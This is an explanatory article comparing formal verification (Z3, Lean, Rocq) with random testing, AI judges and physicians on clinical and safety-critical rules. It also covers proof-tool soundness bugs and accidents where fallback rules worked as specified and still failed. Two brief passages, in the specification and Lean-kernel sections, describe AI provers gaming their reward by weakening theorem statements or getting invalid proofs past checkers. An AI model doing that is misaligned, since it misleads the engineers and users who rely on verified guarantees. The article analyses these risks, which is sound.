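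Testers can also combine the two approaches when they have no access to the code. In black-box checking, a program sends inputs to the running software, infers a state machine from the responses and model checks it. In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found that, for bugs that appear only after a long sequence of events, this is far more effective than existing methods of generating tests from a formal model.

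### 832 clinical rule sets

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* compares Z3 with random tests, AI judges and physicians on the same clinical rules. Its benchmark, CIV-Bench, released in June 2026, contains 832 items, 612 of which violate their specification. Some items cover a single visit. For instance, a rule set must never recommend two drugs that are dangerous together. Others are state machines that follow a patient over several visits. If a clinician records an unmet social need, that need must stay open until some event resolves it. A "stress tier" of deliberately hard puzzles, such as one faulty override hidden among many irrelevant rules, accounts for 84 of the violations.

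The researchers took the correct answers from their separate program, which used no solver. It tried every input to each rule set and explored the reachable states of each state machine. If they had taken the answers from Z3, a mistake in the translation into formulas could have counted as a success.

| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Violations wrongly passed | Average time per item |
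|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 612 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 s |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 43 | 0.004 s |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 11 | 6 | 30.2 s |

Random tests cannot raise a false alarm here, since every alarm comes with an actual violation. To see where the tests missed violations, the researchers graded the items by depth, roughly the number of conditions that must coincide or visits that a violation must span. The random tests found every violation up to depth four, 56.5 percent at depth six, all at depth eight, 50 percent at depth ten and 35.7 percent at depth twelve. The next table converts these percentages into counts. Its last column applies the formula (1 − p)ⁿ as if each level of depth were one independent yes-or-no condition.

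| Depth | Violations | Missed by random tests | Misses the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4 | 508 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 62 | 27 | 0 |
| 8 | 14 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| 12 | 14 | 9 | 11 |

The researchers attribute the recovery at depth eight to a different mix of items, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. The misses are close to the formula's prediction from depth eight onwards, but not at depth six, where the formula predicts none and the random tests missed 27 violations. The tests also missed exactly 27 violations outside the stress tier, all in items that span several visits, so these are probably the same 27. In those items a test has to draw the right events in the right order, which is much less likely than six coin flips all coming up heads, so depth alone is a poor guide to how many tests a rule needs.

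The random tests' score also depends heavily on the limit of 1,000 tests per item. At the speed the researchers measured, a million tests per item would take seconds and would almost certainly find a defect that needs twelve yes-or-no conditions. But each further condition doubles the number of tests required, so a million tests would almost certainly miss a defect that needs 40 conditions, just as a thousand would miss one that needs 20.

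### AI judges and physicians

Each AI judge received the rules and the specification in a clean format, with neutral names that gave no hints, and had one attempt to decide whether the rules met the specification and, if not, to give an example of a violation. GPT-5.5, which the researchers describe as the strongest model available to them at the time, found as many violations as Z3, and all its examples replayed correctly. Before the comparison, the researchers had predicted that Z3 would find more than a judge. GPT-5.5 took about 2,000 times as long per item as Z3, but it finished the whole benchmark in 82 minutes, so time would hardly be an obstacle for a company checking one set of rules.

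Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, matched GPT-5.5 on every item outside the stress tier. Within that tier it made 17 errors, 11 of them false alarms and 6 of them violations it passed as safe. (It missed ten violations in total, and the published results do not explain the other four.) Its detection rate fell from 95 percent at depth six to 79 percent at depth twelve. Testing it only on the realistic rules would not have revealed these failures.

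The judges also had an easier task than they would in a clinic, where the relevant facts are spread across a patient's records. In August 2026, Scale Labs published CliniCARE-Bench, in which 16 AI systems had to find evidence in real hospital records and apply clinical policies to it. Their accuracy ranged from 65.3 to 76.1 percent, and fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points when the researchers penalized forbidden shortcuts in reasoning. Some of those cases are medically ambiguous, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from CIV-Bench. Z3 could not be used for the task until someone had converted the records into values for its variables.

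An AI can also help test rules without judging whether they are correct. *LLMs in the Heart of Differential Testing* (2024) describes a language model that reads medical rules and writes tests for them. The researchers run each test on a real rule engine and on a simple reference program, and a difference between the results may indicate a defect. A useless test wastes some time but does not certify a faulty rule.

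Three physicians independently examined 30 of the CIV-Bench items, 20 of which contained a violation. By majority vote they found 16 and raised one false alarm. On the same items, Z3 and the AI judge found all 20 violations, and random tests found 18. The physicians found three of the four violations at depth four and one of the four at depth six. The physicians also often disagreed with each other, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A panel this small gives only rough percentages, but the result is a reason not to rely on expert reading alone to find out how rules interact. Medical knowledge is still needed to decide what the rules should guarantee, and a physician wrote the specifications for CIV-Bench.

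### Copying errors, and an error in the verifier

CIV-Bench also applies Z3 to three published guidelines. Besides the infant-fever rules, these include a guideline on severe high blood pressure in pregnancy, which calls for urgent treatment if the upper reading is at least 160 or the lower at least 110. The third is a stroke guideline, which forbids a clot-dissolving drug if blood pressure is at or above 185/110 or there is bleeding inside the skull. Z3 proved that a faithful version of each guideline met its specification.

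The researchers then introduced a realistic copying error into each set of rules, and Z3 produced an example of a patient whom the faulty rules would mistreat. In the pregnancy rules, they replaced "or" with "and", so a patient with only one dangerous reading would go untreated. In the stroke rules, they left out the limit on the lower reading, so a patient above that limit could receive the drug.

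These examples show that the method works on rules that medical bodies wrote, but they are weak evidence that it finds more errors than testing. Suppose the faulty infant rules send home every infant older than 21 days with no abnormal finding except a high white-cell count. That covers 39 of the 1,696 possible cases, or 2.3 percent, and the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss them is less than one in a billion. A tester could also run all 1,696. Proof becomes more valuable after somebody corrects the error, when the tester wants to know whether any others remain and the table is too large to test in full.

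The researchers found the verifier's own bug, which briefly made it count timeouts as proofs, by testing its verdicts against known answers. The perfect score in the table belongs to the repaired version. Similar defects occur in commercial tools. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Equifuzz, a program that tests equivalence checkers, which try to prove that two versions of a hardware design behave identically. Equifuzz found several bugs in major commercial checkers, including some that let a checker prove a false statement. Developers have since fixed them.

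### How far the clinical result carries

CIV-Bench does not show when a solver is necessary. Its items are small enough for a program to try every case, and the program that established the right answers would have scored 100 percent. A solver is useful when the rules have too many cases to try, but Z3 may run out of time on those rules. Z3 never ran out of time on CIV-Bench after the researchers repaired the verifier.

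Apart from the three guidelines, the rules are also synthetic, and the researchers wrote them in a format their verifier could translate. A hospital's rules may contain exact doses, time limits and unwritten exceptions. The study did not include the filters that companies place around clinical chatbots, so the AI judges' scores do not apply to those products.

The paper is a preprint, and its researchers work for Waymark, a company that provides medical and social services to patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. But they released the benchmark and the code, so others can repeat the comparison, and they reported the result that contradicted their prediction.

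### Guided tests against a model checker in aerospace

Unguided random testing is a weak baseline. Aerospace engineers had earlier compared model checking with the work of professional testers and with guided search.

*Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes a trial on the software that manages redundant parts in a drone's flight controls. Two teams worked independently from the same requirements. One team wrote 62 properties for a model checker and found 12 errors. The other spent almost half as much time on testing and found none. Many of the errors appeared only when several failures happened at nearly the same moment, which testers seldom try. Miller and colleagues, who had developed the translation tools for the model checker, attribute the difference mainly to a test programme that was not comprehensive. Lockheed Martin, the drone's manufacturer,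 put six of the errors in categories that do not affect flight safety, and three more concerned features that nobody had yet implemented.

Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations*, gave testing a better chance. An aerospace company supplied eleven designs in Simulink, a graphical language for control systems, with 92 requirements and faults of kinds the company had met in practice. The researchers tested each requirement with 30 runs of a hill-climbing search, and also applied QVTrace, a commercial model checker that used Z3 and k-induction.

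| Design | Requirements | Violations found by guided tests | Violations found by model checker | Requirements proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to autopilot if the pilot is not in control | 13 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Choice between three redundant sensors | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Warning before a pull-up becomes impossible | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Two connected liquid tanks | 32 | 11 | 3 | 19 |
| Complete aeroplane with autopilot | 11 | 5 | could not translate | 0 |
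| Six other designs | 30 | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 40 | 23 | 41 |

Guided testing found every violation that the model checker QVTrace did, plus others that it missed. The aeroplane's continuous motion was too complex for QVTrace to translate. In the tank design, several violations appeared only after about 500 or 1,000 time steps, but the bounded checks could not get past step 260. Two of the researchers worked for the company that sells QVTrace, so they are unlikely to have set out to make it look bad.

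The results differ for the three designs at the top of the table, which resemble the monitors and fallback rules in a vehicle. QVTrace settled all 19 of their requirements, averaging less than a second each. The switch to autopilot is itself a fallback rule, with a pilot as the primary controller. Two of its six violations each appeared in only one of the 30 test runs. If the true rate is one in 30, a tester who repeated all 30 runs would have a (29/30)³⁰, or 36 percent, chance of missing such a violation. Each run took 3.6 minutes on average, while QVTrace needed about 0.2 seconds to find a violation.

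Nejati and colleagues recommend running the model checker first and using guided tests wherever it fails. Together the two methods left only 11 of the 92 requirements undecided. For a driverless car, this approach would mean proving the switching rules and testing the complete vehicle, including its motion.

### What stands behind "no violation found"

It hardly matters which method finds a violation, because anyone can replay the counterexample. *Between Testing and Verification* says that, in practice, the main value of both testing and model checking is finding bugs. By that standard, GPT-5.5 did as well as Z3 on CIV-Bench, and guided testing did better than the model checker on the Simulink designs.

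The methods differ in what they establish when they find no violations. Passing random tests puts a limit on the failure rate for similar inputs. An AI judge's verdict is as reliable as its record on similar rules. GPT-5.5 caught all 612 violations, so by the rule of three its miss rate on such rules is probably below 0.5 percent. Z3's score gives the same limit, so the reason to prefer Z3 is that `unsat` covers every input in the formal model, however rare. If the solver and the translation are correct, Z3 cannot miss a violation. Nobody has a comparable argument for an AI judge, and Qwen3-8B's results show how accuracy can drop when the rules get harder. An AI judge could close this gap by writing a Lean proof instead of giving a verdict, because Lean's kernel would check the proof.

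Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article describes the difference in terms of probability. Testing supports the claim that a failure rate is below some number above zero. Proof supports a claim of perfection, that the software has no faults of a certain kind, and the uncertainty is about whether that claim is true. In 1993 they thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, although they believed no such problems existed yet. A fallback rule with a few dozen states is a good candidate. Working out how confident an engineer should be in such a proof would require records of how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting them.

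## Verified software in use: defects that proofs found and defects they missed

The records that Littlewood and Strigini asked for in 2011 are still scattered across audits of a few verified systems, bug reports about the proof tools, and large batches of recent AI-written proofs about everyday software.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

A fuzz test feeds a program generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz runs such tests continuously on widely used open-source libraries, so the bugs that remain tend to be rare. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which the AI model Claude tried to prove that no input could make such a test fail.

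Claude proved no-crash theorems for 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries. Each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The fuzz tests already contained most of the specification, because a test fixes how the input reaches the library and what counts as a failure. Anthropic restated the expected outcome as a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked it. The theorems are about machine instructions rather than source code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

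The work took a few weeks. The proofs run to 180 million lines, about 750,000 per test, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, or a billion lines in all, according to Keles (2026) in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Nobody will read that much proof, or needs to if the proof assistant's kernel and the theorem statements are right. For comparison, the team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about 20 person-years on a proof covering about 8,700 lines of C, completed in 2009. That proof established much more, however, because it showed that the code does what its specification requires.

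Claude found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years. A defect blocks a proof even when it is too rare for random tests to trigger.

The guarantee covers only the code that the chosen tests call. Its formal model describes a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget on a RISC-V processor, whereas most phones and servers use Arm or x86 chips. A program that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy the same theorem. For a car's controller, a proof of this kind would rule out a software crash during a stop, but it would not show that the controller ever brakes. Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude could not prove, and has invited others to check the work.

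### The specification now takes most of the effort

AI quickly became good at writing proofs about software. A September 2025 benchmark tested AI models on "vericoding", which means writing programs from formal specifications and proving them correct. On about 12,500 specifications, the models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that passes its proofs to an SMT solver, 44 percent in Verus, a similar system for Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from about the same time, describes an AI agent that completed many hard proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

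For *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy the functions of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review by a second AI agent. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for defects that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

The vericoding benchmark supplied the specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) uses results from several research groups to show that AI does much worse when it has to write those as well. In one benchmark, leading AI models described existing distributed systems in a formal language. Their syntax was nearly perfect, but they scored only about 46 percent on agreement with the code. In another, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Of its statements, 89.5 percent compiled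 and 60.5 percent were faithful to the original.

In one example of a vacuous proof, researchers gave a translation program the false claim "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The program translated it into Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the Lean version is true and Lean will accept a proof of it.

Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and formal models. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with specifications and models, but the measurements come from others. Mathematicians have met the same problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its results. Xena points out that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

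A few years ago, a team with a fallback rule might have had the resources to prove only one property. Now an AI can attempt dozens, and the team mainly needs someone to notice when a theorem covers only faults that last for all seven steps, rather than any fault. An AI rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken statements in this way, so people should write each statement or at least approve it.

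Engineers can also introduce defects into the rules on purpose. If an engineer changes the three-mode car so that braking leaves its speed unchanged, the proof of the seven-step promise should fail. The proof that v = 0 whenever the mode is Stopped will still pass, because the car now never reaches Stopped from any speed above 0. An engineer who had proved only that safety property would learn from this test that the specification doesn't require the brakes to work.

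### Bugs just outside the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

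Several of these bugs would be familiar to designers of fallback rules. If an operating-system error prevented a restarting Verdi server from opening its saved data, the server continued as if there were none. One of IronFleet's tools reported a successful proof when the prover had crashed.

The three-mode car could easily acquire a bug of this kind. Its Lean version limits the AI's request with `min pick 10`, where `pick` is a natural number. A programmer might write the same limit in C:

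```c
int limit(int pick) { return pick < 10 ? pick : 10; }
```

This function is not a faithful copy of the Lean version, though it looks like one, because a C `int` can be negative and a `Nat` cannot. If the AI component requests −3, the function returns −3 and the car may reverse. No theorem about the Lean version covers this case.

A more recent example is a version of the compression library zlib with proofs in Lean. Fuzzing it 105 million times found no memory errors in the application code, according to an account quoted by jmason.ie (2026), but exposed two bugs outside the proofs. One allowed a denial of service and was in a part of the program that had no specification. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

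kirancodes.me explains how a ZIP file of only 156 bytes triggers the runtime bug. The file declares a compressed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own bookkeeping, the 64-bit sum wraps around to 23, and the program then reads data into a 23-byte buffer with almost no limit on the amount. An engineer who compiled the car's `step` function and ran it as the controller would depend on the same runtime.

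Developers of verified cryptography have had similar experiences. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over a decade, bugs repeatedly appeared in wrappers and interface code while large verified components stayed free of them. Symbolic Software (2026) objects that this distinction does not help users. A bug in an internal layer of libcrux, one of the libraries Cryspen discusses, made the library produce wrong cryptographic results, which affected users regardless of which layer was at fault. The objection is fair, and it also applies to fallback rules, because a passenger's safety depends on the whole car, including the parts that were not verified.

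None of these cases shows how the verified parts would have fared without a proof. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) provides the best evidence on that question. Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs, many of them in the stages that optimize code. They found no bugs in the optimizing stages of the CompCert compiler, which come with a proof. They did find errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover at the time. After its developers fixed those errors, about six years of processor time turned up no further case of wrong code. The tests were evidently able to find bugs of this type, since they found them in the other compilers.

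A verified system also depends on its hardware. The seL4 proofs assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes, that the startup code and a few hundred lines of assembly are correct, and that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, but a later proof covers the machine code for some processors. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read an operating system's protected memory. The Intel version of seL4 was also vulnerable, although the proofs contained no errors.

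A buyer therefore learns little from the words "formally verified" without a list of what the proof covers. Gunton examined an October 2025 announcement of formal verification for the processor components of a system called SP1 Hypercube. The proofs established strong security properties for some parts, but they had known limitations, and reviewers later found more gaps.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

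Lean's kernel is supposed to reject every wrong proof, but in July 2026 its developers fixed two bugs that let it accept some. The Lean Language Reference credits Patrick Hulin with finding the first, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel did not properly check whether certain hidden definitions contained variables that nothing had introduced. To exploit this bug, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks were already possible. Comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, was not affected.

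The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

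The Lean 4 kernel mishandled nested inductive types when they were combined with phantom parameters. A nested inductive type is, for example, a tree whose nodes contain lists of further trees, and a phantom parameter is one that none of the type's data uses. With this combination, part of a definition bypassed the type checker. The Lean Language Reference acknowledges that an attacker could use this to prove anything, even with comparator. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used nested inductive types to prove 0 = 1 without any axioms, so an axiom report alone would not have revealed the fault.

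Independent checkers help with such bugs, because a second team is unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs, did not have this one. But Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that Kumar's false proof passed nanoda too, because it also exploited an unrelated bug there, which has since been repaired. Two checkers protect much less against someone who searches for a false proof that both accept than against an honest mistake. Researchers have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to Machine Logic.

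The release notes describe both July bugs as ones that malicious programs could exploit, and do not name any honest proof that either bug invalidated. The car's proof does not use nested types, so the second bug could not have affected it. The danger is greater with a long proof written by an AI, because training that rewards accepted proofs can also reward getting invalid proofs past the checker. Anyone who doubts an old proof can recheck it with a repaired kernel, but large proofs take a lot of computing resources to check. When Xena tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and the job required a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

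Errors outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof of a few lines because of a defect in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text strings.

### Wrong answers from SMT solvers

SMT solvers are much larger than Lean's kernel, and researchers have found far more bugs in them. Winterer (2022), in *Finding 1,500+ Bugs in the SMT Solvers Z3 and CVC5*, describes tests built from formulas whose correct answer is known in advance. One method, semantic fusion, starts with two satisfiable formulas, for example x > 0 ∧ x < 1 and y > 5. It adds a variable z that stands for x + y, and replaces some of the x's with z − y and some of the y's with z − x:

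x > 0 ∧ z − y < 1 ∧ z − x > 5

Any solution of the original formulas also gives a solution of this one, for example x = 0.5, y = 6 and z = 6.5. A solver that returns `unsat` for this formula has a bug.

Many of the 1,500 bugs were crashes, which do not produce false proofs. A wrong `unsat` is more dangerous than a wrong `sat`, because it leaves no counterexample to replay. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check that could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs. Fallback rules rarely need finite-field arithmetic. The car's rules use comparisons and small sums, and the code that handles these is among the most heavily used in any solver, so an undetected error there is less likely.

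Teams more often struggle with unstable proofs, which fail after a trivial change to the query or a solver update. Cebeci and colleagues (2025) diagnosed 11 unstable Z3 queries and found that solver bugs caused the instability in six. Unstable proofs take up engineers' time but don't create a safety risk, as long as the build accepts only `unsat`.

Besides having Lean check the solver's reasoning, an engineer can guard against a wrong `unsat` by running the same query through a second solver. For a rule as small as the car's, an ordinary program can also try every case.

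### Keeping the formal model and the code in agreement

Most of the defects described above arose where proved logic interacted with something outside the proof, so teams with verified software also test it. Amazon's developers wrote a formal model of the policy language Cedar in Lean and proved properties of the model, but they wrote the product in Rust because it suits production better. They generate large numbers of policies and requests, run each through both versions and compare the answers. They reported in 2024 that the proofs had exposed four bugs and that this and other randomized testing had exposed 21 more.

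In Andrews and Zhang's work, an agent compares each Lean copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before it tries to prove anything. This avoids wasting work on proofs about inaccurate copies, which are worth little. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case in which an AI model was asked for a formal description of a particular database program and produced what was essentially the textbook version of its protocol. The description passed every check but had little to do with the program.

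Such comparisons can also go wrong if the tested code differs from the code in use. Runtime Verification compared part of the Linux kernel, written in C, with a new version in Rust. One mismatch arose because the test had compiled the C code without an option that the real kernel uses. While tracing this mismatch, the team found an actual defect. The code computes the size of an image buffer by multiplying bits per pixel, width and height as 32-bit numbers, then dividing by 8. For an image of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels with 32 bits each, the product is exactly 2³², which wraps around to 0.

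After the repairs, the two versions agreed on 54,019 runs, although a rare disagreement could remain.

A small fallback rule allows a stronger comparison. The original three-mode car has 33 combinations of mode and speed, two possible fault signals and 11 permitted requests, which makes 726 cases. A test can run all of them through both the Lean function and the compiled controller in well under a second. If the controller keeps no hidden memory, agreement on every case proves that it matches the Lean function for permitted requests. The test should also check that the controller rejects requests the formal model cannot express, such as −3. Counterexamples from Z3 should be added to the same tests so that repaired defects cannot return unnoticed.

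The other approach is to prove properties of the shipped code. Category Labs, which is verifying the implementation of the Monad blockchain, tried both. For one feature, it proved properties of the design, but the proof missed a problem in the implementation, which had diverged from the design. For another, it proved properties of the C++ code and found undefined behavior (an operation whose result the language does not define) that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

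*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete compiled Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to describe formally than RISC-V processors but much more common. Such a proof still depends on an accurate description of the processor and the operating system, so tests on the real hardware remain necessary.

### What years of use can show

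A fallback rule that has worked for years in thousands of cars may have had few chances to fail. Suppose a fleet drives a million hours and its AI component fails once every 10,000 hours. The fallback has then acted about 100 times. If it worked every time, the rule of three shows only that its failure rate is below 3 percent per fault, with 95 percent confidence. A few minutes of simulated faults can support a much lower bound.

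Counts of known bugs are also hard to interpret. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 because they searched for them, while a system that nobody audits has no reported bugs. Teams that write proofs may also be more careful in other ways, so the proofs may not fully explain the good record of verified components. CompCert is the best evidence that the proofs themselves helped, because the same careful developers wrote its unproved parts, and those parts did contain bugs.

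Operating experience is more useful for finding false assumptions. Meltdown became public nine years after the first seL4 proof, and further work on that proof would not have revealed it. A car maker can look for false assumptions before a failure occurs by having the car record, on every drive, how long each control step took, how often a sensor reading was missing and how much speed each use of the brakes removed. If the proof assumes that a braking step removes at least 2 units of speed and the logs from wet weather show a step that removed only 1, the assumption is false, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

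## When the fallback works as specified and people are still harmed

False assumptions often come to light only after an accident. Investigators may find that the fallback met its specification, but that the specification assumed something untrue about the sensors, the surroundings or the safe state itself. An aircraft in Warsaw and two fleets of driverless cars in San Francisco failed in this way. In each case, an engineer could have proved the rule as written without preventing the failure.

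### Warsaw, 1993: waiting for signs of a landing

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. Besides its wheel brakes, an airliner slows down with ground spoilers, which are wing panels that destroy lift, and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Deploying either in flight is dangerous. In 1991, a thrust reverser opened in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, causing a crash that killed 223 people. The A320 therefore keeps both systems locked until its sensors indicate a landing.

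The official investigation, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the exact conditions. Let L and R mean that the left and right main shock absorbers are compressed, and W that the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots. Once the crew has selected the devices, the rules are:

spoilers extend ⇔ (L ∧ R) ∨ W

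reversers deploy ⇔ L ∧ R

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in wind, so they flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as their airline's manual allowed, and banked right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. Compressing a shock absorber takes a load of 6,300 kilograms, and at that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. The left leg did not register a landing until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The wheel-speed condition was not met sooner, probably because the tyres were sliding on a layer of water. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and a pilot and a passenger died.

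The braking logic followed its rules. Its safety property, that the devices never deploy in flight, held throughout, but a progress property, that they deploy soon after a landing, failed. The logic relied on sensors to detect a landing and wrongly assumed that a landed aircraft always compresses both legs or spins up its wheels. It therefore kept the devices from deploying, which is safe in the air but was dangerous on the runway.

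Without the delay, the aircraft might have stopped in time. It decelerated at an average of 2.1 metres per second squared during its rollout. At that rate, braking from first contact, at 87 metres per second, would have taken roughly 1,820 metres, and 2,030 were left. But the wet runway may have offered less grip at the higher speed.

The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The crew landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10, when they could still have aborted the landing. The commission added that the design of the braking systems had limited what the crew could do, since they could not override the lock. It recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override. An override would have helped in Warsaw, but it would also let a pilot mistakenly open the reversers in the air.

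### Two variables for every fact

The A320's crew manual said that the spoilers extend at touchdown of the main landing gear. A pilot would take "touchdown" to mean the moment the wheels meet the runway, but the computer responds to a sensor reading. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* rewrites the manual's descriptions as state diagrams and recommends using two variables for every condition in the outside world, one for the fact and one for the sensed value.

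In Z3, this separation exposes the assumption that failed:

```python
from z3 import *

landed, left, right, wheels = Bools("landed left right wheels")
spoilers = Or(And(left, right), wheels)

s = Solver()
s.add(landed, Not(spoilers))
print(s.check())   # sat

s.add(Implies(landed, And(left, right)))
print(s.check())   # unsat
```

The variable `landed` represents whether the aircraft is on the runway, and the other three variables are sensor readings. The first query checks whether the aircraft can be on the runway with its spoilers locked. One solution has the right leg compressed, the left leg uncompressed and the wheels turning slowly, as in Warsaw. The last `s.add` line states the assumption that a landing always compresses both legs, and the solver then finds no violation. A reviewer who sees that line can ask about crosswinds and wet runways, but a formal model with a single variable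 for the landing and its detection would have no such line.

### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her some 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

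Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the fallback rule. After a collision, the car either pulls over out of traffic or stays where it is, depending on who else is involved, where the impact was and how severe it seems. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for the company, and Cruise (2024) filed that analysis with a California regulator. The public version blacks out the details of the rule, but the part that mattered was roughly this:

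pull over ⇔ collision ∧ side impact ∧ ¬(in the outermost lane)

After a frontal impact with a person, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, but two inputs to the rule were wrong. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, so the collision software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule would have let it stay, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. Under the formula, correcting either input would have kept the car still. If the car had been one lane further in, the misjudged impact alone would have made it move.

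The rule classed anything other than a vehicle as a person, so it made no difference that the software had lost track of what the object was. But the rule had no equally cautious default for where the object was. If unreliable tracking had counted as a possible frontal impact, the car would have stayed put. Engineers could use the two-copy query for missing measurements to prove that less certainty about the point of impact never leads to a less cautious response, but the formal model would first have to represent that uncertainty.

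Driving more test miles would probably not have exposed the defect. Cruise later estimated that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, so the expected number of such collisions was about 0.5 at most.

Cruise's software update would have kept the car stationary in this crash, but Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, sees a deeper error in the choice of safe state. Under the standard definition, a "minimal risk condition" is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available. The roadside may be a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but the car has to drive there, and the rule was based on the assumption that this was safe. Koopman argues that a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby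 is, including anyone underneath. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

### San Francisco, 2025: waiting for an answer

Waiting for a person has its own costs. The power cut that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco, in December 2025, had darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that replies fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. In simplified form, the rule was:

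unsure at a dark signal → stay stopped until staff reply

Waymo says the cars did what this rule requires. The false assumption was that people outside the cars would reply soon. If 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, the newest request has 600 ahead of it and a wait of 15 minutes.

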